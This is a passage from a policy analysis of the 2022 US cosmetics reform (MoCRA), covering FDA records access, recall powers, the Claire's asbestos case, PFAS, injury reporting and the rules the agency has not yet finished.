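Nudelman argues that this standard is weaker than the one the FDA had used since 1975. The older standard covered safety under both customary use and "reasonably foreseeable conditions of misuse", and Congress left out the second part. This criticism is fair, since people leave hair dye on too long and children eat lip balm. She also says that the act tacitly allows companies to test only for immediate reactions, such as irritation, and to ignore long-term effects, such as cancer. The text supports this claim less well. The act does not explicitly require companies to study chronic effects, but it also does not limit "injurious" to injuries that appear quickly, and an expert could hardly be reasonably certain that a product was safe without considering whether it could cause cancer.

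In practice, much depends on what the FDA will accept as adequate substantiation, but it has said little about this and requires no particular test. Blessing (2026) reported in *Cosmetics Industry Update* in April that the agency had still issued no guidelines interpreting the requirement. The FDA's website mentions a manufacturer's own ingredient tests, articles in scientific journals and the findings of the industry's expert panel, and suggests testing the finished product for microbes. A cautious company will probably do all of this, but a careless one might just keep a few articles about its main ingredients on file and call that substantiation, and the FDA would not normally find out.

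### When the FDA can see the safety file

Companies keep their safety evidence and do not submit it to the FDA. The U.S. Code lets the agency see and copy it only if the agency reasonably believes that a product is likely to be adulterated in a way that threatens "serious adverse health consequences or death". Officials must first present their credentials and a written notice, and can then ask for the records they need to decide whether the product is adulterated and dangerous. They can also ask for such records on other products they reasonably believe are likely to have the same problem, perhaps because a supplier sold one contaminated ingredient to several brands.

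Congress therefore only partly closed the gap that its auditors described in 1978. A cosmetic without adequate evidence of safety is adulterated, but the FDA can't ask for the evidence unless it already has reason to think the product is dangerous. An official who suspects that a company's safety file is empty, but has heard of no injuries, does not seem to have grounds to check.

Complaint records are easier to get than the safety file, because inspectors can see them at any inspection without first suspecting a violation. An inspector could read the complaint records, find a pattern that makes adulteration likely, and use it to demand the safety file. The draft guidance lists adverse event reports and consumer complaints among the most likely triggers for a request.

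This might not have worked for WEN. The inspectors would have found the pattern, but in 2016 the FDA could not name a harmful substance in the conditioner, so it might have struggled to show that adulteration was likely. It would also have needed to treat hair loss as a serious health consequence. Congress included hair loss in its definition of a serious adverse event, but it used a different phrase for records and left that phrase undefined. Most examples in the FDA's guidance involve dangerous bacteria, solvents or heavy metals, but a milder one involves pigments that may cause allergic reactions in some people. The FDA evidently does not limit the threshold to threats to life, which would help in a case like WEN.

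Even when officials meet the conditions, some papers are off limits under this power. They cannot demand:

- recipes or formulas;
- financial or pricing data;
- most personnel data;
- research data, except evidence of safety;
- sales data, except records of shipments.

Because formulas are excluded, the FDA can learn which ingredients are in a conditioner but cannot use this power to demand the exact proportions. In 2016 it had to measure the preservatives in WEN with its own tests. According to the draft guidance, it could now ask for the company's laboratory results on the ingredients and the finished product, which might give it much the same information. The exception for shipments is also useful, since shipment records give a rough idea of how many people use a product. But the FDA can get these records only once it suspects serious harm, and it would often need them earlier, to judge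 whether the number of complaints is suspicious.

The remaining supporting duty is to follow good manufacturing practice, which covers matters such as factory hygiene and quality control. Congress left the FDA to write the rules, with simpler requirements for smaller businesses, but the agency had not proposed any by April 2026. Once it issues them, a cosmetic made in breach of them will count as adulterated, even if nobody has found a fault in the product itself.

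### Small firms, drugs and confidentiality

A company counts as small if its US cosmetics sales have averaged less than $1 million a year, adjusted for inflation, over the previous three years. Under the U.S. Code, such a company does not have to register, list its products or follow the manufacturing rules, but it must still report serious adverse events and keep evidence of safety. The FDA may therefore receive an injury report about a product and a workshop it has no record of, much as it might have before 2022, though it would have the product's label as well as the report.

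The exemption does not apply to makers of products that:

- regularly touch the mucous membrane of the eye;
- go into the body by injection;
- are meant for internal use;
- change a person's appearance for more than 24 hours and are not normally removed by the user.

Tattoo ink is an injected cosmetic, so even a tiny ink maker must register and list its products. Contamination is a good reason for this requirement. The Congressional Research Service mentions a survey of sealed tattoo and permanent makeup inks sold in the United States that found microorganisms in 49% of them.

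Products that the FDA also regulates as drugs, such as antidandruff shampoo, are exempt from nearly all of the new duties, including injury reporting, because drug law has its own rules.

The act restricts what the public can learn from these reports and filings. The FDA must remove personal details from an injury report before releasing it. When answering a freedom of information request, it must also withhold the brand names registered to a factory, the factory identified in a product listing, and any fragrance ingredients it has demanded. The act neither requires nor forbids publishing the injury reports. Nudelman complains that it makes neither the reports nor a summary of them public "in any manner". The FDA had been publishing cosmetics reports since 2016, and its current website has a dashboard where anyone can search them. A future administration could take the dashboard down without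 breaking this law.

### What states can still do

MoCRA bars states from having rules that differ from or add to the federal ones on registration, product listing, manufacturing practice, records, recalls, injury reporting and safety substantiation. A state could not, for example, shorten the reporting deadline from 15 business days to five, or require companies to report the milder rashes that the federal definition leaves out. The FDA can, however, share reports with state officials.

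A single set of rules has advantages for reporting. If fifty states collected reports under fifty definitions, they could all miss a pattern spread thinly across the country, and companies would spend much effort deciding which form to send where. The drawback is that no state can try out a better rule, so mistakes in the federal definition will last until Congress or the FDA corrects them.

States kept more freedom over ingredients. They can still ban an ingredient or limit how much of it a product contains. In 2022, California and Colorado both banned the intentional use of PFAS, a group of long-lasting synthetic chemicals used in some makeup, while MoCRA only told the FDA to study PFAS in cosmetics. States that already required companies to report ingredients to them can continue to do so, but Nudelman points out that no state can adopt a new reporting requirement for ingredients.

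The reform also preserves injury lawsuits under state law. Customers can sue over a harmful conditioner whether or not its maker reported their complaints to the FDA, and their lawyers can ask for the company's records without first showing that the product is likely to be adulterated. Complaints came to light this way in the suit against Guthy-Renker.

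## Asbestos in Claire's makeup and the recall power Congress added

On 5 March 2019 the FDA told the public not to use three makeup products from Claire's, a chain of shops popular with girls and teenagers, because a government laboratory had found asbestos in them. Asbestos is a fibrous mineral linked to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest and abdomen. Claire's had refused the FDA's request to recall the products, and the FDA had no power to order a recall.

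### From the first tests to the recall

Others found the problem before the FDA did. In 2017 a lawyer in Rhode Island, worried about her daughter's glitter makeup, sent samples to an independent laboratory, according to Refinery29's *The FDA Just Confirmed The Presence Of Asbestos In Makeup From Claire's* (2019). Reports of asbestos that year involved products from Claire's and Justice, another chain aimed at young girls. Justice recalled eight products on 5 September 2017, and Claire's took eight makeup sets off its shelves on 22 December.

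These dates come from a statement, printed in full by the trade magazine Happi, from the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, and Susan Mayne, head of its food safety center. They explained that outside laboratories had done the 2017 tests, so the FDA wanted to confirm the results itself. On 23 March 2018 it asked for help from a laboratory run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency for workplace safety. The laboratory reported eleven months later, on 23 February 2019.

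The three products named in the 2019 warning were not among the sets that Claire's had withdrawn in 2017, and they stayed on sale while the FDA waited. The consumer group U.S. PIRG had published tests in March 2018 that found asbestos in the same three products, according to WGBH's *FDA Says It Found Asbestos In Makeup At Claire's* (2019). Insurance Journal's *FDA Warns of Asbestos in Claire Cosmetics; Seeks New Rules on Talc* (2019) reports that the Dutch safety regulator had also ordered Claire's to remove several makeup products from its shops in the Netherlands. Claire's disputed the Dutch results too.

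After the FDA's warning, Claire's said it had taken the three products out of its stores and was removing its remaining cosmetics made with talc, a mineral that can be contaminated with asbestos. But it also said the FDA had mischaracterized fibers as asbestos and had issued the warning despite the company's attempts to discuss the matter, according to WSVN's *FDA warns of asbestos in Claire's makeup, company disputes*. A recall is meant to deal with products already sold, and removing stock from stores did nothing about the makeup children already had at home.

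Claire's announced a recall on 12 March but still disputed the results, according to ABC News' *Claire's issues voluntary recall of 3 makeup products* (2019). HBW Insight's *Nearly 50,000 Claire's Packages Recalled; More ED Drugs In Supplements* reports that the recall covered nearly 50,000 packages. In its notice, Claire's offered full refunds for products sold since October 2016.

The company's refusal could have delayed the recall by at most 17 days, the time between the laboratory's report and the recall, while the testing took eleven months. Faster testing would have protected Claire's customers more than a recall power, though Gottlieb and Mayne had good reason to ask for one.

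### The disputed fibers

*Report of Evaluation of Cosmetics and Cosmetic Talc for FDA* (Crane, 2019) describes the laboratory's tests of seven cosmetics, five of them from Claire's, and two samples of talc. Analysts looked for long, thin particles under a light microscope, then used a scanning electron microscope to see each particle's shape and X-rays to identify the elements in it. They found fibers of tremolite, a mineral that can occur as asbestos, in three of the Claire's products and in Justice's shimmer powder. One fiber from the Claire's contour palette was 109 micrometers long and 0.4 micrometers wide.

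The laboratory also used X-ray diffraction, which identifies minerals by how their crystals scatter X-rays. This method detected no asbestos in any sample. Crane said the amounts were very small and probably below the method's detection limit, which is generally about 1% of the material.

Crane called the tremolite fibers "likely asbestos", so Claire's could still dispute the finding. Tremolite is not always asbestos, and grinding can break minerals into long splinters that resemble asbestos fibers. A second laboratory, the FDA contractor AMA Analytical Services, removed much of the doubt by using a transmission electron microscope, which the FDA considers necessary to confirm asbestos in these products. The FDA's table of the results shows asbestos in the same lot of the contour palette and in a different lot of the compact powder.

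### Harm that takes decades to appear

Claire's said in its recall notice that it knew of no injuries from the products. This was probably true, but the company could have said the same if the makeup had contained large amounts of asbestos. People cannot see, smell or taste small asbestos fibers, and exposure causes no immediate symptoms, as the City of St. Louis Department of Health's *Health Alert* (2019) explained to residents that month.

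*Exposure to cosmetic talc and mesothelioma* describes 166 people exposed to cosmetic talc who were diagnosed with mesothelioma between 2014 and 2021. On average, they had first used talcum powder 52 years before their diagnosis, with a range of 20 to 83 years. A collection of cases like this does not prove that talc caused the cancers, and 44 of the patients may have been exposed to asbestos in other ways. But even a 20-year delay is far too long for a warning system that relies on injuries.

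Suppose an eight-year-old used one of the contaminated palettes in 2018 and it eventually made her ill. She would be diagnosed in 2038 after the shortest interval in that group, or in about 2070, at age 60, after the average interval. To report it, she would have to remember a palette she owned as a child and connect it with her cancer. MoCRA's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the company receives her complaint, and by then nobody would still be using the product. The company needs to keep complaint records for only six years, so it would not have useful files from the time either.

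Complaints can give useful warning of injuries that appear quickly, such as hair loss or an infected tattoo. Six of the seven tattoo ink recalls before 2015 followed reports of infections or skin reactions, according to *Recalls of tattoo and permanent makeup inks in the United States*. Eight later recalls began when FDA surveillance and inspections found microorganisms in inks on the market. So testing is close to the only option for asbestos, but it also helps with quicker harms because it can find a contaminated product before anyone complains.

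The FDA's tests for asbestos have had mixed results. In 2010 it surveyed 34 cosmetics and talc from four suppliers and found none. AMA's later survey found asbestos in nine of 52 products, eight of them from two companies, Claire's and Beauty Plus (FDA 2020). The FDA also doesn't choose products at random. For its 2023 testing, it said it considered price, popularity on social media, whether a product was marketed to children or to women of color, and outside reports of contamination. AMA's survey therefore doesn't show that one in six talc cosmetics contains asbestos.

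Asbestos test results depend heavily on the method used. In AMA's survey, light microscopy detected tremolite in only two of the nine contaminated products, so a company that relied on it could have passed the other seven in good faith. Congress told the FDA to standardize asbestos testing, but the agency missed the deadline.

A negative asbestos test also applies only to the lot tested. The FDA found asbestos in one lot of Johnson's Baby Powder but not in another, according to its *Baby Powder Manufacturer Voluntarily Recalls Product for Asbestos* (2019).

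### How the FDA can order a recall

Congress gave the FDA the power it had lacked in the Claire's dispute through section 611 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which MoCRA added. The U.S. Code's *Mandatory recall authority* sets out the following procedure:

1. **Findings.** The FDA must determine that there is a reasonable probability that the cosmetic is adulterated or misbranded, and that using it or being exposed to it will cause "serious adverse health consequences or death".
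2. **Voluntary recall.** It must give the responsible person a chance to stop distributing the product and recall it voluntarily. It may set a deadline.
3. **Order to stop distribution.** If the company refuses or misses the deadline, the FDA can order it to stop distributing the product immediately.
4. **Hearing.** The company can have an informal hearing, no later than 10 days after the order, on whether there is enough evidence to justify it.
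5. **Decision.** The FDA then cancels the order, continues it until a specified date, or amends it to require a recall. A recall order includes a timetable and a schedule for progress reports.
6. **Public notice.** If it orders a recall, the FDA must make sure that there is a press release naming the product and describing the risk. Where practicable, the release must also tell consumers which similar products are unaffected.

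Only the FDA commissioner can order a recall or cancel a recall order, and the commissioner cannot delegate either power. This restriction does not explicitly cover the earlier order to stop distribution, so a less senior official can apparently issue that. When the FDA issues either kind of order, it can make the company notify manufacturers, distributors, importers, shops and the public.

A company that disobeys an order commits a prohibited act, and the government can prosecute or ask a court for an injunction. Small businesses are exempt from registration and listing, but not from these orders. Section 611 doesn't cover products that are also drugs or medical devices, though the FDA may be able to recall them under other laws.

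The sequence of steps favors the company. The first order stops further sales but does not require anyone to retrieve what customers have already bought. The FDA can require that only after offering a hearing, and section 611 sets no deadline for the decision that follows. In the meantime, the FDA can still warn the public, as it did in 2019.

### The threshold for serious harm

The first finding is easier to make than it would have been before 2022, because a cosmetic now counts as adulterated if it lacks adequate evidence of safety. The second finding is much more restrictive. Snow and van Laack (2026) point out in *When FDA Can Make You Recall That Mascara* that it matches the standard for a Class I recall, the most serious of the FDA's three recall classes. A Class II product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or carries only a remote chance of serious harm. A Class III product is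 unlikely to harm anyone. The FDA can ask for a recall in any class, but it can order one only if the danger meets the Class I standard.

All but one of the tattoo ink recalls described earlier were Class II, even though some involved outbreaks of infection in several states. The exception was a range of inks that caused blistering, scarring and, in some cases, serious disfigurement. If the FDA classified similar cases the same way today, it could not order recalls in most of them.

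The FDA interpreted the law in *Questions and Answers Regarding Mandatory Cosmetics Recalls*, a draft guidance published on 18 December 2025. It finalized the guidance in October 2026, according to Ritter's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Mandatory Cosmetic Recalls* (2026). The law firm alert *FDA Explains Its Mandatory Cosmetics Recall Authority* (2026) says the draft closely follows the statute's wording. Guidance is not binding and cannot change the steps Congress laid down, so its main use is to tell companies how officials expect to apply them.

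In the draft, the FDA applies "reasonable probability" to both findings. This makes a recall easier to justify, since one could read the statute as requiring the agency to show that the product *will* cause serious harm. It remains unclear whether hair loss would be enough for a recall order, because the draft repeats MoCRA's list of serious adverse events and adds only that "certain of these situations" may count as serious harm, depending on the circumstances.

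The FDA listed seven kinds of evidence that it may consider:

- significant safety problems seen during inspections;
- tests of ingredients, finished products or surfaces in the factory;
- epidemiological data, such as signs that the product has already caused disease or injuries;
- the vulnerability of the people who use the product, for example infants or pregnant women;
- reports of serious adverse events;
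- complaints from consumers and businesses;
- the company's failure to stop distribution or recall the product voluntarily.

The last item, a company's refusal, is odd because it may be a good reason to issue an order but is not evidence that the product is dangerous. Claire's might have refused because it believed its own tests. Epidemiological data, adverse event reports and complaints generally come after people have been hurt, so they would be little use against asbestos in a new product. The FDA would have to rely mainly on inspections, laboratory tests and information about who was using the product.

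### Claire's makeup under section 611

If the FDA had had this power in 2019, the first finding would have been fairly easy to make. Asbestos may injure users, so makeup containing it is adulterated. Claire's could have argued at the hearing that the fibers were something else, but the FDA would have needed only a reasonable probability, and Crane's "likely asbestos" seems enough.

The second finding would have been harder to make. The laboratory had found very small amounts of asbestos, and the Associated Press' *Claire's recalls makeup after asbestos warning* (2019) notes that the greatest risk is to people with frequent, long-term exposure. A child who wore the eye shadow to a few parties was probably very unlikely to develop cancer from it. But US agencies and the World Health Organization generally agree that there is no known safe level of exposure, and the customers were children,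 whose vulnerability the draft guidance takes into account.

Whether the FDA can order a recall depends largely on whether it considers the risk to one child or to everyone who uses the product. If each package had a one in a million chance of causing a fatal cancer (an invented figure), nobody would call death a reasonable probability for any one child, and even across 50,000 packages the chance of any deaths would be only about 5%. If the risk were one in 10,000, the FDA should expect five deaths across those packages, although each child would still almost certainly be unharmed. Section 611 refers to "the use of or exposure to such cosmetic" and doesn't specify whether this means one person's use or everyone's. The FDA would presumably argue for everyone's, which seems the more sensible reading for a product sold to thousands of people.

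Even if the FDA had made both findings, an order to stop distribution would have achieved little, because Claire's had already taken the products out of its stores. If the FDA had issued that order on 5 March, the hearing could have taken place as late as 15 March, three days after Claire's announced its recall. Bad publicity may have worked faster here than the formal procedure would have. The power would have been more useful against a company that kept selling its stock despite the headlines.

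### Suspending a factory's registration

A recall removes a particular product, but sometimes the problem is in the factory. MoCRA also lets the FDA suspend a facility's registration, which bars anyone from putting its cosmetics on the US market. To do so, the FDA must find, as for a recall, a reasonable probability that a product made there will cause serious adverse health consequences or death. It must also reasonably believe that other products from the facility may be affected, because the failure is widespread or the agency can't isolate it to particular products.

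A factory that had mixed contaminated talc into several brands of face powder might meet that test. Without a suspension, the FDA would have to pursue each brand separately, with an offer and perhaps a hearing for each, and it might miss one. Suspension is severe because it also stops sales of products that may be safe. The FDA can't use it against small businesses that are exempt from registration, and would have to order a recall or go to court instead.

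### Whether the threat of an order works

The FDA appears never to have ordered a cosmetics recall. An order would be hard to miss because the law requires a press release, though one that only stopped distribution might attract less attention. On its recall policy page, the FDA says it expects companies to keep recalling most offending cosmetics voluntarily.

The recall power plausibly works without being used, because companies know that an order may follow if they refuse to recall a product. But voluntary recalls since 2022 are weak evidence of this, because companies did much the same when the FDA had no such power.

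| Date | Product | Hazard | Could the FDA order a recall? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Justice shimmer powder and seven other products | Asbestos | No | Voluntary recall |
| March 2019 | Three Claire's products | Asbestos | No | Refusal, then voluntary recall |
| May 2019 | Another Claire's makeup set and a Beauty Plus palette | Asbestos | No | Voluntary recalls |
| October 2019 | One lot of Johnson's Baby Powder | Asbestos | No | Voluntary recall |
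| September 2024 | Dynarex baby powder | Asbestos | Yes, if it met the harm test | Voluntary recall, later expanded |
| May 2025 | Sacred Tattoo ink | Microorganisms | Yes, if it met the harm test | Public warning |

Claire's had refused the FDA's recall request in March 2019, but in May, when another of its products tested positive for asbestos, it recalled that product before the agency updated its public alert (FDA 2019). The FDA's legal powers had not changed in between, but Claire's had been through a public dispute over asbestos in children's makeup. Companies eventually recalled all nine products that tested positive in AMA's survey.

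The medical supplier Dynarex recalled its baby powder in 2024 after routine FDA sampling found asbestos in it (Dynarex, 2024). Nobody had reported an illness, according to RT Magazine's *Dynarex Expands Baby Powder Recall*. The company then found that it had used the same bulk talc in other lots and recalled those too. The threat of a recall order may have encouraged Dynarex, but so may the prospect of lawsuits, and Johnson & Johnson recalled baby powder in 2019 without any such threat. Better evidence that the new power influences companies would be a company that refused an ordinary recall request and then agreed once the FDA formally offered it the chance to recall voluntarily under section 611.

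The tattoo ink warning, listed in the FDA's *Cosmetics News & Events*, shows that the FDA still relied on publicity more than two years after it gained the recall power. A public warning does not rule out a recall, though, and the contaminated ink might not have met the harm test. The FDA cannot threaten to order a recall for Class II hazards.

Publicity does not always lead to a recall either. The FDA's 2016 warning about WEN did not, as the law firm Perkins Coie later noted. Section 611 might not have changed this, because the FDA would still have had trouble making the first finding.

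Apart from the penalties for refusing, a company has a reason to recall voluntarily because it can then write the announcement itself. Claire's said it was acting "out of an abundance of caution" over the "possible presence" of asbestos and still had confidence in its products. Under a recall order, the FDA would have had to ensure that a press release described the risk. That difference may matter a good deal to a company that sells makeup to children.

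A company that cooperates with a recall still has to find the product. The Dynarex expansion alone covered 1,020 cases, or about 40,000 bottles, according to the FDA's *Dynacare Baby Powder by Dynarex*. The powder had gone to distributors in 35 states and was also sold through Amazon. Customers could check the lot number on their bottle, but the law does not require lot numbers on cosmetics, according to the FDA's recall policy page. Without them, a company that discovers one bad batch may have to recall everything it has sold, because shops and customers cannot tell which bottles came from that batch.

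## What the 2022 reform has produced by late 2026

The FDA does not seem to have ordered a cosmetics recall under MoCRA yet, but other parts of the law have produced results. Companies have had to report serious injuries since December 2023, and the FDA began enforcing registration and product listing in July 2024. The agency now knows much more about which cosmetics are on sale and who makes them. It has made much less progress on the rules Congress told it to write about how companies make, test and label their products.

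### The new registers

By 30 June 2026, companies had registered 16,398 facilities and listed 1,298,361 products, according to the FDA's *Registration & Listing of Cosmetic Product Facilities and Products*. Kozlowski gives totals of 5,176 and 35,102 for the voluntary program that MoCRA replaced. The table also includes two counts from the intervening period, one from the FDA's *Report on the Use of PFAS in Cosmetic Products and Associated Risks* (2025) and one from Mondaq's *MoCRA Update*.

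| Date | Registered facilities | Listed products |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary program, closed March 2023 | 5,176 | 35,102 |
| 30 August 2024 | Not given | 430,134 |
| 1 January 2025 | 9,528 | 589,762 |
| 30 June 2026 | 16,398 | 1,298,361 |

The new register holds 37 times as many products as the old voluntary one. The market did not grow that much in three years, so before the reform the FDA probably had no record of most cosmetics on sale. The FDA cautioned in its *Cosmetic Registration Reports* that the voluntary figures did not cover every company or product. Companies filed only 222 products in February 2023, the voluntary program's last full month.

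The new register took a long time to fill. It grew by more than 700,000 listings between January 2025 and June 2026, more than doubling in size, although the FDA had been enforcing the requirement since July 2024. Probably only a minority of the additions were new products. The market research firm Mintel, whose data the FDA used in its PFAS report, recorded about 20,000 launches of beauty and personal care products in the United States in the year to July 2024, though it surely misses many small brands. Much of the growth presumably came from companies listing products that they should have listed earlier. Nobody knows how many products are still missing, partly because many small businesses do not have to list theirs.

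A listing does not mean that the FDA has checked the product. In September 2026 the agency told factories, retailers and brands that it does not issue certificates verifying a facility's registration, presumably because some had been asking for them.

### Searching the listings for PFAS

The best example of what the register can do is the study of PFAS that MoCRA required. Some companies add these chemicals to makeup to repel water and oil or to smooth the skin. The FDA published its report in December 2025, on the day it was due, according to *We'd Been Waiting Forever*, a commentary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory.

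Congress had not defined PFAS, so the FDA had to decide what to look for before it could search. It proceeded as follows:

1. It adopted a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which covers nearly any chemical with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom of a particular kind.
2. It searched an industry dictionary of cosmetic ingredients for names containing "fluoro" and checked the results against the definition, which left 176 chemicals. It then added polyvinylidene fluoride, which the search had missed but a Swedish study had found.
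3. It looked for these 177 chemicals in the 430,134 product listings that companies had filed by 30 August 2024. It found 51 of them in 1,744 products, or 0.41% of the total. Eye shadows alone made up a fifth of these products.
4. It picked the 25 chemicals that appeared in ten or more products. They accounted for about 96% of all the uses it had found.

When the FDA ran the same search on the old voluntary register, it found only 32 of the chemicals, in 570 products, but these products made up 1.71% of that register. The voluntary data therefore missed most of the products containing PFAS and made PFAS look four times as common as they were in the mandatory listings. The companies that volunteered information were probably not typical of the market. Five of the 25 chemicals that the FDA went on to review did not appear in the old register.

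Trends are also hard to read from voluntary data. The number of products in the old voluntary register containing PTFE, the chemical used in nonstick pans, fell from 249 in 2019 to 79 in early 2023. The decline may well be real, since Mintel's figures also show fewer launches of products with PTFE, and the FDA suggests that companies may have been responding to state bans. But the mandatory listings contained 490 such products in 2024, so anyone relying on the voluntary count would have badly underestimated how many remained.

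### What the FDA concluded about the 25 chemicals

For each chemical, FDA scientists looked for earlier assessments by government agencies and expert panels, then for published studies and European registration files. If they found nothing there, they checked suppliers' safety data sheets.

Where they had enough data, they calculated a margin of exposure. This is the highest dose at which studies found no harm, divided by the dose a user is likely to absorb. If the highest harmless dose in animals is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day and a user absorbs 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day (both invented figures), the margin is 500. Toxicologists generally consider a cosmetic ingredient low risk if its margin is 100 or more.

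The FDA assessed 25 PFAS. It had low safety concerns about five, including PTFE, when used as intended. It identified a potential concern about one, perfluorohexylethyl triethoxysilane, in body lotions that contain it at the highest concentration in use. It lacked the toxicological data to reach a conclusion about the other 19, which account for more than half of the PFAS uses in the listings.

The FDA could not determine from the register how much of each chemical a product contained, because MoCRA does not require companies to disclose concentrations. The FDA understands that Canada, Brazil and the European Union do require this. It had to collect figures instead from published papers, industry surveys and suppliers' brochures. It also questioned nine companies that had used PFAS, and five replied. The listings include 124 products with perfluorohexylethyl triethoxysilane, but they do not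 show which body lotions, if any, contain enough of it to cause concern.

The FDA also studied only PFAS that companies add on purpose. Arnall Golden Gregory criticizes the agency for ignoring contamination, since PFAS can also get into a product through impure raw materials. Product listings would not have helped much to detect contamination, because a company lists only the ingredients it knows about. For example, a face powder made with talc that contains asbestos would be listed as containing talc.

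MoCRA requires companies that use the 19 chemicals whose safety is undetermined to hold adequate evidence that their products are safe. Some may have unpublished studies that would answer the FDA's questions, but a lack of published data gives the agency little basis to demand their safety files. The report also acknowledges that the presence of PFAS does not by itself make a cosmetic adulterated. FDA scientists therefore searched public sources for evidence that companies should already have had.

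The FDA has since promised more resources to fill the gaps in the data. It intends to review the remaining 26 chemicals "as resources permit".

### More injury reports and a public database

The number of adverse event reports companies send the FDA has more than tripled since MoCRA took effect, according to Kozlowski, who does not give the number of reports or the years compared. The figure excludes reports from consumers and doctors.

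The FDA opened its public dashboard of cosmetics reports, updated in real time, in September 2025 (FDA, 2025). In March 2026 it moved the data into the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single database meant to cover every type of product it regulates. The new system replaced separate databases for vaccines, for drugs and cosmetics, and for animal drugs and foods, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. The FDA also planned to add its historical reports and better tools for analysis.

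Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, adds that the system takes consumer complaints, allegations of misconduct and whistleblower submissions. Whistleblowers could expose hazards that injury reports reveal too late. Decades before a customer falls ill, a factory worker might know that nobody tests the talc for asbestos.

Kozlowski expects public access to encourage consumers and doctors to file more detailed reports. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Launches Dashboard to Provide Access to Real-Time Adverse Event Data* (2025) suggests that companies could also learn from reports about their products, but cautions that the data are limited and do not establish a product's overall safety. Kelley Drye's *FDA Signals Increased Cosmetics Oversight through MoCRA Implementation and Other Regulatory Efforts* warns the industry that consumer groups, competitors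 and lawyers looking for clients will read the reports too. It helps to have more people looking for patterns, but publicity and lawsuits also generate reports, as they did with WEN and talc.

### Why three times the reports does not mean three times the harm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people a year complain to companies about serious injuries, and companies pass 5% of these complaints to the FDA, which receives 500 reports. If a new law makes companies pass on 15%, the FDA receives 1,500 reports with no increase in injuries. Even if fewer injuries reduced complaints to 8,000, the FDA would receive 1,600 reports if companies passed on 20%. Something like this probably happened after 2023, because the law changed what companies had to report and there is no obvious reason for cosmetics to have become three times as dangerous.

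The increase in reports doesn't show how well companies comply with the law either. Reports would triple whether companies went from passing on 5% of serious complaints to 15% or from 30% to 90%. An inspector can find out what share a particular company passes on by comparing its complaint file with the reports it has sent.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Investigators can still look for unusual patterns in the reports without knowing how many people use each product. One common method from drug monitoring is the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of reports about one product that mention a particular problem, divided by the share of reports about all other products that mention it.

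The following example uses invented figures for a conditioner.

| | Reports mentioning hair loss | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conditioner | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| All other cosmetics | 200 | 4,000 | 5% |

Hair loss makes up 40% of the reports about this conditioner and 5% of the reports about everything else, a ratio of 8. That is a good reason to investigate, but it does not mean the conditioner makes people eight times as likely to lose their hair.

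The calculation does not include the number of users. With 40 reports, the ratio is 8 whether 10,000 people used the conditioner (one report per 250 users) or ten million did (one per 250,000). As with WEN, some injuries also go unreported, and some of the reported hair loss may have other causes.

The ratio depends heavily on which products the conditioner is compared with. Few people report hair loss from lipstick, so almost any conditioner would stand out against cosmetics as a whole. If 500 of the 4,000 other reports concern hair products and 150 of those mention hair loss, the share is 30%, and the conditioner's ratio against other hair products is only 1.3.

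Publicity can also change the ratio. If an FDA warning about the same conditioner led another 100 people to report hair loss, 140 of its 200 reports would mention hair loss, and the ratio would jump to 14. If the warning concerned a rival brand and prompted 1,000 reports of hair loss, the share of reports mentioning hair loss for all other cosmetics would rise to 24%. The first conditioner's ratio would fall to about 1.7, although the product had not changed. The surge of WEN reports in 2016 could have hidden a problem with another conditioner in this way.

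MoCRA now requires companies to report significant hair loss but not a mildly itchy scalp, so hair loss will probably make up a larger share of the reports from companies that obey the law. A careful analyst would therefore compare company reports only with other company reports, preferably from the same years.

Even so, an investigator who finds a ratio of 8 can do more with it now than in 2016. FDA staff can read the individual reports, remove duplicates, look up the conditioner's ingredients in its listing and check whether other products with the same ingredients have a similar pattern. They can then inspect the company's complaint records. These steps would not prove that the conditioner causes hair loss, but they would help the FDA decide whether to pay for laboratory work.

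### Rules that the FDA has not finished

Congress told the FDA to write rules on manufacturing practice, fragrance allergens and asbestos testing. The agency had not completed any of them by the summer of 2026.

The manufacturing rule is the furthest behind. Congress wanted a proposal by 29 December 2024 and a final rule a year later, according to Crowell & Moring's *Cosmetics Under the Microscope*. The FDA held a listening session with manufacturers and consumer groups, then postponed the proposal to October 2025. Covington's *MoCRA Implementation* (2025) explains that by September 2025 the agency had moved the rule to its list of long-term actions, which meant it was unlikely to publish a proposal within a year. Without the rule, the FDA can act against a cosmetics factory dirty enough to contaminate its products, but it has no detailed manufacturing standard to enforce.

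The FDA was due to propose a rule on fragrance allergens in June 2024. The rule would make companies name these allergens on the label so that people with allergies could avoid them. The FDA moved its target to January 2025, then May 2026, then November 2026. ChemRadar's *US FDA 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) lists the November date for this proposal and for another, also postponed several times, to ban formaldehyde in hair-straightening products that users heat. Covington describes the FDA's published dates as "aspirational". Even if the FDA meets these targets, it must still take public comments on the proposals before it can issue final rules.

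The FDA's first proposed rule under MoCRA would have required manufacturers to test cosmetics containing talc for asbestos by two established methods. Any amount of asbestos would have made a product adulterated, according to Citeline's *FDA Publishes Long-Awaited Talc-Testing Proposal Under MoCRA*. Requiring two methods was sensible because light microscopy often missed the asbestos in the FDA's earlier survey. But the FDA withdrew the proposal after objections, as PRIA's *FDA Backs Off Asbestos Tests in Talc Cosmetics Amid Pushback* reports. It promised to propose a new rule after reconsidering how to reduce exposure to asbestos.

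The withdrawal matters more than the other delays, because injury reports cannot give timely warning of asbestos. Without a rule on fragrance labels, people with allergies are less informed, but they will notice a rash and may complain about it.

The agency has had more success with guidance, which is easier to issue because it does not bind companies. It has published guidance on registration and listing, drafted guidance on access to records and, as Ritter reports, finalized its guidance on recalls.

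### Money and staff

Kozlowski says the FDA has implemented MoCRA "mostly using existing resources", which suggests that Congress has supplied little of the money the law authorized.

In 2024 the FDA moved its cosmetics office from the food safety center to the Office of the Chief Scientist. Blessing says that this move and a change in the office's leadership delayed the work on MoCRA. FDA commissioner Marty Makary left in 2026, but Kelley Drye did not expect his departure to change the agency's approach to the reform much.

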